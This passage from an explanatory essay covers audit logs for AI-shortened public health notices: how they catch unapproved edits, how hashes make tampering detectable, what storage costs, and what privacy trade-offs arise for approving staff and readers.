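| **System** | Phone-shortening tool, with its model version and instructions |
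| **Test result** | Edit distance 2.5% of the notice; limit 10%; passed |
| **New approval** | None |
| **Version shown** | Version 2, full text stored; includes "Most people can return to work after five days."; on phones from 10.53 |

With this entry, the agency can see that Dr X approved the condition and that the shortening tool removed it. It can also see that the test failed to stop the change because the tool measured the edit against the whole notice instead of the sentence. The agency could then change the test and search the log for other notices that passed in the same way.

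Neither a watermark nor a detector could replace this record, however accurate it became, because a person's approval leaves no trace in the wording. A notice that a medical officer had accepted could be identical to one that nobody had read. To show that a person approved the words a reader saw, the agency needs copies of the text the person accepted and the text the reader received, and a way to check that they match. Signed metadata could carry that information inside a file, but the agency would have to record the approval first, and a reader who copied the text out of the file would lose the proof.

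The log has to store the text itself, not just the instructions that produced it. If the agency keeps only the instruction "shorten to 50 characters" and the name of the model, it may get a different sentence when it tries to reproduce the text. If software writes a new version for each reader, the agency needs to save every version it sends.

A log can be false or incomplete. To make later tampering easier to detect, the agency can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next, and have an outside service time-stamp the latest hash every day. Neither measure helps if someone else was using Dr X's password at 10.42, or if the agency's software never recorded the change. The log also doesn't cover changes made outside the agency's control, such as when a phone condenses the notice into an alert or a reader's browser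 translates it.

### What the log costs

Storing the log costs little. A 200-word notice takes up a little over a kilobyte, so an entry with both full versions and the other details might need four kilobytes. A website that makes 1,000 changes a week would produce about 0.2 gigabytes a year. If readers requested 100,000 versions a month, saving them would take about five gigabytes a year. The agency will probably spend far more on connecting the log to every tool that can alter a text, including tools it buys from other companies.

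The privacy risks are harder to limit. The log shows how long Dr X took over each notice, which helps to spot careless approvals but also lets a manager monitor closely how Dr X spends working time. If the log became public, readers angry about unpopular advice could find out who approved it. The agency could publish only Dr X's role and keep the name in a restricted file.

Readers need more protection than staff, because a request to simplify a page about HIV treatment may reveal something about the person who made it. The agency can record the text it sent and the time without recording who asked. It should leave out readers' questions where it can, though it may need a question to judge whether a chatbot's answer was sound. A newspaper's earlier draft may contain a confidential source's name that an editor removed before publication, so a log that starts at approval is safer than one that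 records the whole writing process.

The EU code's rules for providers that choose to log their systems' output are a useful model. Providers may log only the output, must give the organisations using the system control over what is stored and for how long, and must delete the text securely once it has served its purpose. Signed metadata raises similar problems. In its comments on a draft of the code, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) said that people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata, and warned that companies would handle it inconsistently without clearer guidance.

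Deleting entries early protects privacy but can destroy the evidence, since a patient may complain months after reading a notice. As a compromise, the agency could delete old texts and keep their hashes, the time and the approver's role. If the patient had saved the exact text, the agency could compute its hash and check whether it matched the approved version. If it didn't match, the agency could no longer tell which words the software had changed.
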